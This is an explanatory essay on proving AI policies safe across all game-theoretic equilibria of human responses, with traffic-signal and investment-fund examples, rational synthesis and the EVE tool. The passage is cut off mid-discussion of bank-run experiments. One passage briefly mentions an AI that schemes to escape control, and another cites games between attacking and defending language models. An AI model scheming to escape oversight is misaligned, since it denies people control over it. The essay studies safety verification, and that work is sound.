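# Proving an AI Policy Safe at Every Equilibrium of Human Responses

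## What a safety verifier has to assume about people

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches in which developers give a system a mathematical guarantee about its effects. The guarantee is relative to a model of the world, so it is only as reliable as that model. For an aircraft controller, physics supplies most of the model. But when an AI system directs traffic or manages savings, people change what they do once they learn how it behaves, so any proof about the system must assume something about how people will react.

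One option is to treat people's reactions to the AI as a game in the sense of game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The modeller works out every stable pattern of behaviour, or *equilibrium*, and requires a proof that the AI is safe under all of them. Such a proof, called an *all-equilibria guarantee*, does not depend on guessing which pattern people will settle into.

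### The parts of a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines guaranteed safe AI by three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world, including people. The *safety specification* formally defines which outcomes are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

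They justify this approach by pointing to the limits of testing. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, as long as conditions stay the same. But human drivers may drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them, and then the estimate may no longer hold.

The paper's appendix states the definition in symbols. The *policy* $\pi$ is the fixed rule by which the AI chooses an action, given its past observations and actions. The world model $m$ maps a state of the world and an action to a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification $\psi$ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, which the verifier $V_\psi$ computes or estimates. A system qualifies if $V_\psi(\pi, m)$ falls in a permissible range, which should ideally reflect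 collective deliberation about acceptable risk. For a traffic system, $\psi$ might be the lowest probability, across all the distributions in the world model, of a year without a collision.

The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, to include too much rather than too little. Those effects include human reactions.

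### An accurate model of people is doubtful

Dalrymple and colleagues expect that the world model will often have to describe human behaviour, and they doubt that anyone can build a description that is both interpretable and highly accurate. They remark that a model that good would amount to an artificial general intelligence. So the builder may have to choose between an accurate model whose assumptions auditors cannot inspect and a readable one that will often predict badly.

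Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using *nondeterminism* in the sense that computer scientists use for automata. The world model gives a set of possible behaviours for each person, without assigning probabilities to them. The verifier must then show that the specification holds for every *behaviour profile*, a combination of one behaviour per person. A single behaviour may still involve randomness. The set can stay readable even when the people it describes are complicated. They also allow different standards of rigour within one system, with very strong models of its sensors and weaker ones of its dealings with society.

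The suggestion leaves open the hardest choice, which is which human responses to include in the set. Few useful systems will pass if the set includes everything a person could physically do, but somebody has to justify anything left out.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the broader worry that the world is too complex to model. Many of the scenarios that concern them most involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and they argue that if an AI can be powerful enough to do that, it should also be possible to build a sufficiently accurate world model. This argument is somewhat persuasive for an AI that schemes to escape control, but much less so for harm that arises when many people react to a simple, obedient system, because nobody plans that harm and it can happen even if nobody is able to predict it.

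They also propose including uncertainty about the world model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most $q$ at each step, a policy that is provably safe over $n$ steps should be safe in reality with probability at least $(1-q)^n$. For $q = 0.001$ and $n = 1000$, that is about 37 percent. The formula needs a known upper bound on $q$, which is hard to find for people because the new policy changes their behaviour. Past data may show only how often forecasts of that behaviour failed under the old policy.

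Economists call this difficulty the Lucas critique. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas examined the statistical models economists used to compare government policies. In such a model, next period's economy is $y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, e_t)$, where $x_t$ stands for policy and other outside forces, $e_t$ for random shocks, and $\theta$ for parameters estimated from past data. To compare policies, economists varied $x_t$ and held $\theta$ fixed. But $\theta$ summarises the decisions of consumers and firms, whose best choices depend on what they expect in the future, so a new policy changes $\theta$ too. A model can therefore forecast well in the short term and still be useless for judging an untried policy. Economists disagree about how much this matters in practice. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) contrasts Rudebusch's 2005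 finding that the critique had modest empirical importance for models of monetary policy with Lindé's 2001 argument that a standard statistical test cannot detect its effects in small samples. The critique may not apply to small policy changes at all. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites an argument by Leeper and Zha that the public may take a long time to notice a modest change. That argument does not apply to an AI policy that people know about and that visibly changes their incentives.

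### Games and equilibria

One repair is to model what people want and derive their behaviour from that. If wants are more stable than habits, the model can stay accurate when the policy changes.

A *game* consists of players, a list of strategies for each player, and payoffs. A *strategy* is a complete plan for what to do. A *payoff* is a number that measures how much a player values an outcome. A *best response* is a strategy that gives a player the highest possible payoff given the others' strategies. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which everyone plays a best response, so no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. If $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff, $s_i^*$ that player's equilibrium strategy and $s_{-i}^*$ the equilibrium strategies of the others, then $u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \geq u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*)$ for every player $i$ and every alternative $s_i$.

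Take an AI that controls the signals at a crossing, which two drivers approach from different roads every morning. Each can come slowly or fast. Under the AI's policy, two slow cars both get through in one cycle, while a slow car that meets a fast one has to wait. The payoffs, with driver A's first, might be these:

| | B drives slowly | B drives fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A drives slowly** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
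| **A drives fast** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the other driver is slow, a driver gets 4 by driving slowly and 3 by driving fast. If the other is fast, the driver gets 0 by driving slowly and 2 by driving fast. Each driver does best to match the other, so there are two equilibria in which nobody randomises: both slow, and both fast. Suppose the specification forbids two fast cars at the crossing at once. Then only the slow equilibrium is safe. In the fast one, both drivers would be better off if both slowed down, but neither gains by slowing down alone. In a third equilibrium, each driver comes slowly with probability 2/3. Slow and fast driving then have the same average payoff, and both cars arrive fast on one morning in nine.

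The *response game* of a fixed AI policy is the game it creates among the people who react to it, and the *equilibrium set* is the set of all equilibria of that game. Changing the policy changes the game. For example, if the AI holds the green light for a slow car even when the other car is fast, the slow driver's payoff in that case rises from 0 to 3. Driving slowly is then the best response to anything the other driver does, since it gives 4 rather than 3 when the other driver is slow and 3 rather than 2 when the other driver is fast. The only equilibrium is therefore the safe one, in which both drive slowly.

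Some games studied in AI research also have both a safe and an unsafe equilibrium. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a stylised race and, in one part, limits the players to two strategies, always safe or always unsafe. Mutual unsafe play is the only equilibrium when the maximum risk attached to unsafe play is below about 0.515, and mutual safe play is the only one when that risk is above about 0.921. Between those values, both are equilibria, and the payoffs alone do not determine which one the players will reach.

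### Three ways to put people into the world model

The most familiar option is a single forecast, a rule or a probability distribution for what each person will do. Suppose that under the old signals at the crossing each driver came fast on one morning in a hundred, independently of the other. A verifier that relied on this record would predict two fast cars about once in 10,000 mornings under either AI policy, and might well approve both. The forecast needs no theory of what drivers want, and it may be the best model available when a policy doesn't change people's incentives. But it assumes that people will behave the same way under the new policy as under the old one. The first AI policy gives drivers a reason to change their behaviour, because it leaves a slow driver waiting whenever the other is fast.

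At the opposite extreme, the world model can allow every possible behaviour. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human–AI Safety*, come close to this position using control theory, the engineering of systems that respond to feedback. They argue that nobody can judge an AI's outputs in isolation, because those outputs influence what people do, which in turn influences the AI's later outputs. Their example is a chatbot that helps a child prepare food. Telling the child to take a bowl sounds harmless, but it is dangerous if the child then puts a metal bowl in the microwave. A safe answer specifies a microwave-safe bowl, which the chatbot can only work out by anticipating the child's next moves.

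To make this exact, Bajcsy and Fisac give each internal state of the person a *predictive action bound*, the set of actions that the person might take from that state. They then set the AI against an imaginary adversary who picks the worst human behaviour inside the bound:

$$V = \max_{\pi^{AI}} \min_{\pi^{H}} \min_{t \geq 0} \ell(z_t)$$

Here $\pi^{AI}$ and $\pi^{H}$ are the policies of the AI and the human, $z_t$ is the AI's internal picture of the situation at time $t$, and $\ell$ measures the distance from failure. If $V$ is negative, the AI cannot guarantee that it will avoid failure. If the starting state passes the check, a *safety filter* tests each action the AI proposes and replaces the unsafe ones. This keeps the AI's internal picture out of the failure region whatever the person does within the bound. Such an *all-behaviours guarantee* holds for every behaviour in a stated set,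 rational or not.

An all-behaviours guarantee assumes only that the set of behaviours is complete, but it makes the system more cautious. Bajcsy and Fisac report that rigidly pessimistic assumptions about people have often made automated systems overly conservative, even in ordinary encounters. At the crossing, both AI policies fail because two drivers are always able to arrive fast. To pass verification, the system would need something like a physical barrier. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore allow designers to narrow the bound, for instance by excluding reckless acts in which a person knowingly causes harm. That exclusion is sensible, but it depends on assumptions about what people want and know.

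The equilibrium set formalizes that view. The modeller writes down the players, their strategies and their payoffs, and chooses a *solution concept*, the rule for which combinations of behaviour, or profiles, count as rational. These choices determine the equilibrium set, and the verifier checks the specification at each profile in it. The first signal policy fails because both drivers coming fast is an equilibrium. The policy that protects slow cars passes. Of the three models, only the equilibrium set separates policies that give drivers a reason to race from those that do not, a distinction a signal designer would care about.

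This is similar to the nondeterminism that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. However, they describe a set of possible behaviours for each person and a verifier that works through the combinations, whereas an equilibrium is a property of the whole combination. Under the first signal policy, the drivers might both come slowly or both come fast, but one slow and one fast driver is not an equilibrium. A separate list for each person would allow that mismatch, so the world model has to specify which behaviours can occur together. Rational verification, the branch of formal methods that checks whether a property holds in the equilibria of a system of self-interested agents, addresses this kind of question.

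Using the equilibrium set also requires the most assumptions. The model must include everyone whose choices matter, the payoffs must be close to the real ones, and people must actually reach an equilibrium of the chosen kind. Whether they do is partly a question for experiments. On the first morning under a new signal, one driver may approach slowly and the other fast because neither has learned what to expect. A guarantee covering only equilibria would not apply that morning, though one covering all behaviours would.

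### Where the programme stands

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a programme to build guarantees of this type. Dalrymple directed it in its early years. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) proposed that frontier AI and humans should together construct a "gatekeeper", and the hope was for a consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through such verifiable frameworks. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving so fast that funding a dedicated team to train specialised ones no longer seemed worthwhile. The programme would instead work on a broader set of mathematical tools, for uses including software verification and auditable multi-agent systems.

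Nora Ammann, the new director, writes in version 2.0 of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely". The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with applications in cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027.

Human reactions are a small part of these plans. An appendix to the thesis lists about forty example domains, from compilers to water treatment, but none is a market, institution or society to be modelled in its own right. The nearest entries are epidemiology and intervention modelling, healthcare delivery and triage, supply chains, and transport routing and signalling. People respond to decisions in all of these, though the list doesn't cover how a model should represent their responses. The main text mentions macroeconomic modelling as an example of a scientific field where verification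 may have to aim for consistency rather than correctness. But Ammann wants the underlying modelling language to handle nondeterministic as well as random dynamics, so it could in principle represent a set of human behaviours.

Outside ARIA, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a priority, but acknowledges that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct".

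In the closest existing results on equilibria, the players are AI systems. *MAGIC* (2026) proves that in a training game between an attacking and a defending language model, every equilibrium of a certain type is safe if the defender always has a safe reply available. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) derives conditions under which a large population of AI agents has only one equilibrium, in which none of them attacks. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) covers work that defines an aligned policy as the equilibrium of a contest between candidate policies, so the equilibrium describes the AI rather than its surroundings. No published work appears to propose a finished method for guaranteeing that a deployed AI is safe at every equilibrium when the players are people.

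## A proof that covers every equilibrium

The guarantee can be stated exactly even without such a method. Computer scientists have defined a very similar condition for programs that interact with other programs, and they have developed a procedure for checking it.

### The obligation in symbols

Let $\pi$ be the AI's policy and $\sigma$ a combination of strategies, one for each person in the response game. Together they produce an outcome $o(\pi, \sigma)$. Let $E(\pi)$ be the equilibrium set and $S$ the set of outcomes that the specification accepts. The all-equilibria guarantee is

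$$E(\pi) \neq \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad o(\pi, \sigma) \in S \ \text{ for every } \sigma \in E(\pi).$$

In words, the response game has at least one equilibrium, and every equilibrium gives a safe outcome. Without the first condition, a game with no equilibria would pass automatically, since any statement about all members of an empty set is true. When people randomise, the outcome is a probability distribution, and $S$ contains the acceptable distributions, such as those with less than a one percent chance of an accident.

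It is much easier to show that *some* equilibrium is safe, meaning that $o(\pi, \sigma) \in S$ for at least one $\sigma$ in $E(\pi)$. The first signal policy at the crossing meets this weaker condition but not the all-equilibria guarantee. An all-behaviours guarantee replaces $E(\pi)$ with a larger set of combinations. If at least one equilibrium exists and this set contains every equilibrium, the all-behaviours guarantee implies the all-equilibria guarantee.

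*Assume-Admissible Synthesis* (Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur, 2015) gives a definition with the same two parts. The system must have a strategy that leaves at least one equilibrium among the other players, and every such equilibrium must meet the system's objective. The paper compares this with a rule that the system must succeed whatever the other players do. Strategies that satisfy that rule are extremely robust, but the paper notes that often none exists.

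### Ten investors and a fund

The difference between these guarantees shows up clearly in a small example. Ten investors hold one unit each in a fund that an AI manages. A unit is worth 1.5 if the AI keeps it to maturity, but only 0.8 if the AI sells it early. Before maturity, each investor decides privately whether to ask for money or to wait. The specification has two rules:

- Rule one: the AI sells no more than 2.5 units early.
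- Rule two: the AI refuses nobody who asks for money.

Under the *open policy*, the AI pays 1 to each investor who asks, in random order, until the money is gone. It has to sell 1.25 units for each payment (1.25 × 0.8 = 1), so the ten units cover eight payments. The investors who wait split the proceeds from any remaining units equally at maturity.

If nobody else asks, an investor gets 1.5 by waiting and 1 by asking, so "nobody asks" is an equilibrium, and it satisfies both rules. If all nine others ask, eight payments empty the fund, so an investor who waits gets 0. An investor who asks has an 80% chance of being early enough to be paid, which is worth 0.8 on average. "Everybody asks" is therefore also an equilibrium, but it breaks both rules because the AI sells all ten units and refuses two investors. This is a small bank run, in which everyone would be better off if they all waited,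 but no investor gains by waiting alone.

The outcomes in between are not stable. If $k$ others ask, where $k$ is at most eight, an investor who waits gets

$$\frac{1.5\,(10 - 1.25k)}{10 - k}.$$

This is 1.125 when five others ask, so an investor should wait, and about 0.94 when six others ask, so an investor should ask. If one to six investors ask, each of them would rather have waited. If seven to nine ask, those who waited would rather have asked.

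Investors may also randomise. In one equilibrium, each investor asks with probability about 0.58, and three or more ask about 98 percent of the time. Three payments already take 3.75 units, so this equilibrium nearly always breaks rule one.

Under the *capped policy*, the AI pays at most two investors. Anyone it refuses stays in the fund and gets the same share at maturity as those who waited. Two payments use 2.5 units. The other 7.5 units are worth 11.25 at maturity, or about 1.406 for each of the eight remaining investors. A waiting investor can never get less than that. An investor who asks for payment gets either 1 or, after a refusal, the same 1.406. The table compares asking with waiting under both policies, averaging over who gets paid.

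| Others who ask | Open policy: ask | Open policy: wait | Capped policy: ask | Capped policy: wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.406 | 1.135 | 1.406 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.125 | 1.271 | 1.406 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.938 | 1.290 | 1.406 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.325 | 1.406 |

With the cap, each investor does better by waiting, whatever the others do. A strategy that always does worse than another cannot be part of any equilibrium, even one in which people randomise. The only equilibrium is therefore that nobody asks. The AI never has to refuse anyone, because the investors know that it would refuse a third request.

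The capped policy satisfies rule one under all behaviours, because two payments can never take more than 2.5 units. The proof therefore needs no assumption about what investors want. The policy satisfies rule two only at equilibrium, because if three investors request payment, out of panic or by mistake, the AI refuses one of them. No policy that pays 1 for each request could guarantee both rules under all behaviours, since after a third request the AI must either refuse or sell too much. A verifier that accepted only all-behaviours guarantees would reject every such policy, including one that works well for investors who understand it.

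Any cap from one to five payments leaves "nobody asks" as the only equilibrium. At six, the run is an equilibrium again, because if everybody asks, an investor averages 0.975 by asking and gets about 0.94 by waiting. A cap of five is therefore enough to guarantee both rules at every equilibrium, but two is the highest cap that also protects rule one from investors who behave unexpectedly. A careful designer would probably choose two, since a higher cap gains nothing if nobody asks.

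### From one good equilibrium to all of them

Research on these conditions grew out of program synthesis, the automatic construction of a program from a specification. Traditionally, the program has to work whatever its surroundings do. Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig (2009), in *Rational Synthesis*, objected that the other parties usually pursue their own goals rather than trying to make the program fail. Their example is two computers that share files. Each wants to keep downloading and gains nothing from uploading, but neither can download unless the other uploads. Against a hostile partner, the first computer cannot guarantee itself any downloads. But if it announces that it will upload once and then copy whatever its partner did in the previous round, the partner can reach its own goal only by uploading, which lets the first computer keep downloading too.

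Fisman and colleagues named the general problem *rational synthesis*. A solution consists of a strategy for the system and a suggested strategy for every other agent. If everyone follows these strategies, the result must satisfy the system's objective. The suggested strategies must also form an equilibrium of the response game, which is the game the other agents play once the system has committed to its strategy.

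This weaker condition requires only that some equilibrium is safe. The open policy meets it if the fund's manager suggests that nobody ask. Fisman and colleagues defend the approach using the example of a technical standard. When a recognised body publishes a standard, a programmer can reasonably expect other programs to follow it, and if the standard is an equilibrium, the programmer has no reason to depart from it. This defence is convincing for software standards but less so for the fund, because an investor who suspects that six others will ignore the manager's advice does better to ignore it too.

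Kupferman, Perelli and Vardi (2016), in *Synthesis with rational environments*, call the 2009 definition cooperative, because it takes for granted that agents will adopt the equilibrium that somebody suggests to them. They point out that agents may prefer another strategy that is just as good for them, and that a designer sometimes has no way to communicate a suggestion. In their *strong* version, which later authors call non-cooperative, the designer supplies only the system's strategy, and the objective must hold in every equilibrium that contains it. In the notation used above, the cooperative and the strong version are

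$$\exists \pi\, \exists \sigma\, \big(\sigma \in E(\pi) \wedge o(\pi,\sigma) \in S\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \exists \pi\, \forall \sigma\, \big(\sigma \in E(\pi) \rightarrow o(\pi,\sigma) \in S\big).$$

The cooperative formula requires at least one combination to be both an equilibrium and safe. The strong formula requires every equilibrium to be safe. Brenguier and colleagues also require that an equilibrium exists.

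A second file-sharing example shows how the cooperative and strong versions of the problem differ. A system controls the downloads of two users and lets each of them download only if the other has just uploaded. Its goal is for both to keep uploading, while the users care only about downloading. If both users follow the copying strategy, they are in equilibrium and everyone's goal is met. It is also an equilibrium if neither user ever uploads, because a user who starts uploading alone still gets no downloads. Kupferman and colleagues conclude that the cooperative problem has a solution here but the strong one does not. This resembles a run on the fund, in which waiting alone achieves nothing.

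They also show that the two versions can differ even when every agent has a *dominant* strategy, one that is at least as good as any alternative whatever the other agents do. In their example, an agent is satisfied if either of two events happens, but the system needs a particular one of them, and the agent may well bring about the other. A cap of zero would create the same problem in the fund. The AI would refuse every request, so each investor would get 1.5 whether or not they asked. Every combination of choices would then be an equilibrium, including those in which somebody asks and the AI breaks rule two. The cap of two avoids this because an investor who asks is worse off for asking.

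When strategies involve chance, treating a goal as either met or missed may be too crude. *Non-cooperative rational synthesis problem for probabilistic strategies* (2024) therefore states both versions of the problem with a minimum payoff $\mu$ between 0 and 1. The cooperative version requires one equilibrium that gives the system at least $\mu$, and the non-cooperative version requires a system strategy that earns at least $\mu$ in every equilibrium. For the fund, the payoff could be the probability that the AI keeps both rules. The open policy earns about 0.02 in the equilibrium where investors randomise, so it would fail for any sensible $\mu$.

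Condurache, Oualhadj and Troquard (2017) observe in *The complexity of rational synthesis for concurrent games* that a strategy solves the strong version of the problem if every outcome it permits either satisfies the objective or could not result from an equilibrium. A proof can therefore name, for each unsafe outcome, someone who would gain by acting differently. Under the capped policy, an outcome is unsafe only if at least three investors ask. When exactly three ask, each averages 1.135 and could have had 1.406 by waiting. Waiting is also better when more than three ask. An auditor can check this proof with a pocket calculator. No such proof exists for the open policy, because nobody gains by leaving the run.

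Brenguier and colleagues object that definitions based on Nash equilibrium all require the players to somehow settle on the same equilibrium. They propose assuming only that each player avoids *dominated* strategies, meaning those for which some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. Each person can do this without knowing what the others plan. Under the capped policy, asking is dominated, so the fund is safe on this weaker assumption, even if people don't settle on an equilibrium. Under the open policy, neither asking nor waiting is dominated, so the assumption rules out neither. Many useful policies will not have a proof as simple as the capped policy's.

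### Checking a given policy

A verifier only has to check a policy, not find one. *The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Subgame Perfect Equilibria and omega-regular Objectives* (2024) describes rational verification as the simpler problem of checking whether a given system strategy solves non-cooperative rational synthesis.

Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard set out a general procedure for this in *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games* (2023). They argue that a step-by-step model of human behaviour may be impossible to write, while people's broad objectives are easier to identify. Brice's doctoral thesis, *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2024–2025), illustrates when those objectives matter. A hospital lift should reach every requested floor even if a mischievous child keeps pressing one button, so its designers can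 reasonably demand a guarantee against all behaviours. But if a self-driving car had to be safe even when all other drivers conspired to kill its passenger, the best strategy would be not to drive it at all.

The procedure starts from a graph whose vertices are situations and whose edges are moves. Each vertex belongs to one player, who chooses which edge to follow. The player whose strategy is being examined, here the AI, is called *Leader*. Leader's payoff and a threshold $t$ that it must exceed together express the specification. For the fund, Leader could get 1 if it keeps both rules and 0 otherwise, with a threshold of one half.

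Players in these graphs move one at a time and see every earlier move. We can model the fund this way by assuming that the investors come to a counter one after another, each knowing what the earlier ones did, and that the AI answers each request immediately.

The modeller fixes Leader's strategy by writing it as a *Mealy machine*, which has a finite number of internal states. The machine reads the current vertex, updates its state and, when it is Leader's turn, produces a move. For the capped policy, it only has to count payments, so it needs three states, for zero, one and two payments so far. If the modeller leaves some moves open, the machine describes a set of strategies, and the verifier must check all of them. This suits a protocol that leaves its user some discretion.

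Each position in the *product game* combines a vertex of the original graph with a state of the machine, for example "investor 4 decides, one payment so far". If investor 4 waits, the next position is "investor 5 decides, one payment so far". If investor 4 asks, the machine pays, and the next position is "investor 5 decides, two payments so far". After that, the machine refuses every request. Leader controls no positions in this game, because the machine determines Leader's moves. Where the machine leaves a choice open, an additional player called *Demon* makes it. Demon's payoff is always 0, so all choices are equally good for him, and the equilibria of the product game include those for every strategy that the machine allows.

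Brice and colleagues prove that every rational response to every strategy that the machine allows gives Leader more than $t$ exactly when every equilibrium of the product game does. The proof in Brice's thesis translates the equilibria of each game into those of the other. The people have the same choices and payoffs in both games, so a change of strategy that is profitable in one is profitable in the other. Leader has no moves to change, and Demon can't gain by changing his. A computer can therefore search the product game in place of the response game.

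The remaining step is to **check whether every equilibrium** of a single game gives Leader more than $t$. For Nash equilibria, a classical test shows which paths through the graph can be equilibrium outcomes. At each turn along a path, the verifier computes how much the player whose turn it is could secure by leaving the path, if all the others then did their best to punish that player. The path is an equilibrium outcome if no player could secure more by leaving than they get by staying. If an unsafe path passes this test, the guarantee is false.

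Under the capped policy, the first investor to ask for money on any path gets 1, but could have secured at least 1.406 by waiting, even if all the others then tried to cause harm. No path with a request therefore passes the test, so the AI keeps both rules at every equilibrium. Under the open policy, the path on which all ten investors ask does pass. The first eight get 1 each and the last two get nothing. If any one of the ten waited instead, the other nine could still ask and leave that investor nothing.

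That punishment is not very believable, however, because once the first investor has waited, the others would do better to wait as well. To exclude such threats, game theorists use *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, which requires that the players' strategies still form an equilibrium after every sequence of earlier moves. We can find the fund's subgame-perfect outcome by reasoning backwards from the last investor. Anyone who sees five or fewer earlier requests can expect the remaining investors to wait and does better to wait too, so nobody makes a request.

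The open policy therefore fails if the verifier checks all Nash equilibria but passes if it checks only subgame-perfect ones. Brice and colleagues reasonably prefer subgame-perfect equilibrium for games with a sequence of moves. But the policy passes that check only if the queue is public. If investors decide privately, nobody can reassure the others by visibly waiting, so the run becomes a subgame-perfect equilibrium too. A modeller who wrongly assumes a public queue could approve a fund that is vulnerable to runs, even with a correct proof and exact payoffs.

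### What EVE takes in and returns

*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) presents the Equilibrium Verification Environment (EVE), a tool that automates such checks. The user supplies a model of the agents, a goal for each agent and a claim to check.

The model is written in a small programming language. Each agent is a module that controls some true-or-false variables through conditional commands, such as "if $x$ is false, make it true". When several commands are available to an agent, its strategy determines which one it takes. Agents act simultaneously at each step, so the model can directly represent private decisions like those of the ten investors.

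The user writes the goals and the claim in *linear temporal logic*, a language for statements about events over time, with operators for "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". An investor's goal might be "eventually I have more than 1", and the claim might be "the AI never refuses a request".

EVE can report whether the game has a Nash equilibrium, whether the claim holds in some equilibrium, and whether it holds in every one. It can also construct strategies for the agents. In one demonstration, two robots must reach opposite corners of a grid with obstacles, and EVE checks whether both arrive without a collision in some equilibrium. In one layout, no such equilibrium exists because only one robot has a place where it can safely move back and forth while the other passes. In another layout, both robots have such a place, and a safe equilibrium exists. This doesn't prove that every equilibrium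 is safe, since the robots might still crash in others.

EVE checks whether a claim holds in every equilibrium by searching for an equilibrium in which the claim is false. It considers each group of agents who might reach their goals. For every agent outside the group, it finds the situations from which the others could jointly keep that agent from its goal, and it deletes the rest of the game. In what remains, it looks for a path on which everyone in the group succeeds and the claim fails. If it finds one, it returns "no" and gives the strategies involved as a counterexample, which shows a designer how the failure would come about. If there is no such path, it returns "yes", even when the game has no equilibrium, so the user should run the existence check too.

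Checking an AI policy in EVE requires two adjustments. EVE has no Leader and treats every module as a player, but the modeller can give the AI's module only one available command at each step, so that it has no choice to make. The second adjustment, turning the investors' payoffs into goals, is harder because a goal in EVE is either met or not, while the investors care about amounts. If each investor's goal is to end up with more than 1, EVE gives the right answers. The run under the open policy is still an equilibrium, because nobody in it gets more than 1 and waiting alone brings nothing. Under the capped policy, anyone whom the AI pays has missed the goal and would have met it by waiting, so no equilibrium includes a request. But if the goal is to end up with *at least* 1, a difference that is easy to miss in a long model, the cap seems to fail. Every investor then meets the goal by asking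 or by waiting, so any combination is an equilibrium, including those with refusals.

### The AI has to keep to its policy

All these definitions hold the system's strategy fixed while everyone else considers alternatives. Brice and colleagues call an equilibrium *Leader-fixed* if nobody except Leader can gain by changing strategy. Kupferman and colleagues likewise assume that the system keeps following its strategy whatever the agents do. This *commitment assumption* means that the AI will keep to its policy and that people can count on this.

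Under the capped policy, investors wait because they expect the AI to refuse a third request. But if three do ask, an operator who dislikes complaints more than early sales may be tempted to override the AI and pay the third. The definition of a Leader-fixed equilibrium doesn't exclude this temptation, because it doesn't require that Leader would want to keep to its policy. If investors expect the operator to give in often enough, the cap may no longer prevent a run.

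An AI that retrains on people's responses becomes a player itself, because its behaviour then depends on theirs in ways the verified policy doesn't describe. Verifying each version separately is not enough. Suppose retraining moves the fund's AI between a cap of two and a cap of five, each of which is safe on its own, and the AI learns to pay up to five investors when nine or fewer ask, but only two when all ten do. If everybody asks, each investor averages 1.325. If one investor waits instead, the AI pays five of the other nine, and the one who waited ends up with 1.125. No investor gains by waiting alone, so "everybody asks" is now an equilibrium, and in it the AI refuses eight people.

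If the developers fix the learning procedure, they can treat the whole procedure as the policy. The Mealy machine's states then have to record everything the AI has learned, which may make the machine too large to check. The developers can also leave some of the machine's moves open to allow for a range of possible updates. Demon may choose those moves in response to what people do, so the check would cover rules like the one that switches between caps.

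Neither approach works if the developers decide on each update after seeing the results. The model then has to include them as players and specify their payoffs. Freezing the policy between updates helps only if people don't look ahead. An investor who wants a higher cap next year might ask for money now just so that the AI learns from the refusal.

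## Whether people reach an equilibrium, and which one

Even if the AI keeps to its policy, the all-equilibria guarantee depends on people reaching an equilibrium and on nobody being able to predict which one. If people don't reach one, the proof covers situations that may never arise. The verifier would only have to check one equilibrium if somebody could predict it. Economists have tested both assumptions by paying volunteers to play games with several equilibria.

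### Identical incentives, different equilibria

A classic test is the minimum-effort game of van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Each person in a group privately chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned, in dollars,

$$0.60 + 0.20 \times (\text{lowest effort in the group}) - 0.10 \times (\text{own effort}).$$

Each person earned $1.30 if everyone chose an effort level of 7, and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A person who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Any effort level is an equilibrium if the whole group chooses it, because one person's extra effort is wasted and lowering effort loses that person more money than it saves. Everyone prefers the equilibrium at 7.

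*An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) recounts experiments in which groups of 14 to 16 people began with widely scattered efforts and heard only the lowest one after each round. Within ten rounds, 72 percent had dropped to effort 1. The experimenters then made effort free for some of the groups, and 96 percent of people reached effort 7 by the fifth round. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84 percent fell to effort 1 within five rounds. So people understood the game well enough but didn't trust the rest of the group. In pairs with a fixed partner and the same payoffs, 90 percent reached effort 7 within seven rounds.

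Group size matters so much because the more people there are, the less likely they are to all choose 7. Suppose the others choose either 7 or 1. Then choosing 7 is better than choosing 1 only if the chance that *all* of them choose 7 is above one half. If each person independently chooses 7 with probability 0.95, that chance is 95 percent with one other person and 46 percent with fifteen others.

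These results are evidence against the claim that nobody can predict the equilibrium. Anyone who had watched a few large groups could have forecast the next collapse, and Myung and Romero (2013) note that earlier experiments typically found coordination harder in larger groups and when effort costs more. But a related game was much less predictable. Players in groups of nine earned more the closer their effort was to the group's *median*, and they also earned more when that median was high. With few exceptions, each group settled at its first-round median, which varied considerably between groups, so a modeller would have needed to know how the first round went to forecast the result.

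### When bank runs become common

Arifovic, Jiang and Xu (2011), in *Experimental Evidence of Bank Runs as Pure Coordination Failures*, looked for the conditions that make a bad equilibrium likely. They ran eight sessions of ten students each in Canada and China. In each round, every student had one unit in a simulated bank and chose whether to withdraw it or wait. If everybody waited, each received 2, and if everybody withdrew, each received 1. The researchers varied what the bank promised to early withdrawers, which changed the share of depositors who had to wait in order for waiting to pay as much as withdrawing. They kept each share fixed for ten rounds.

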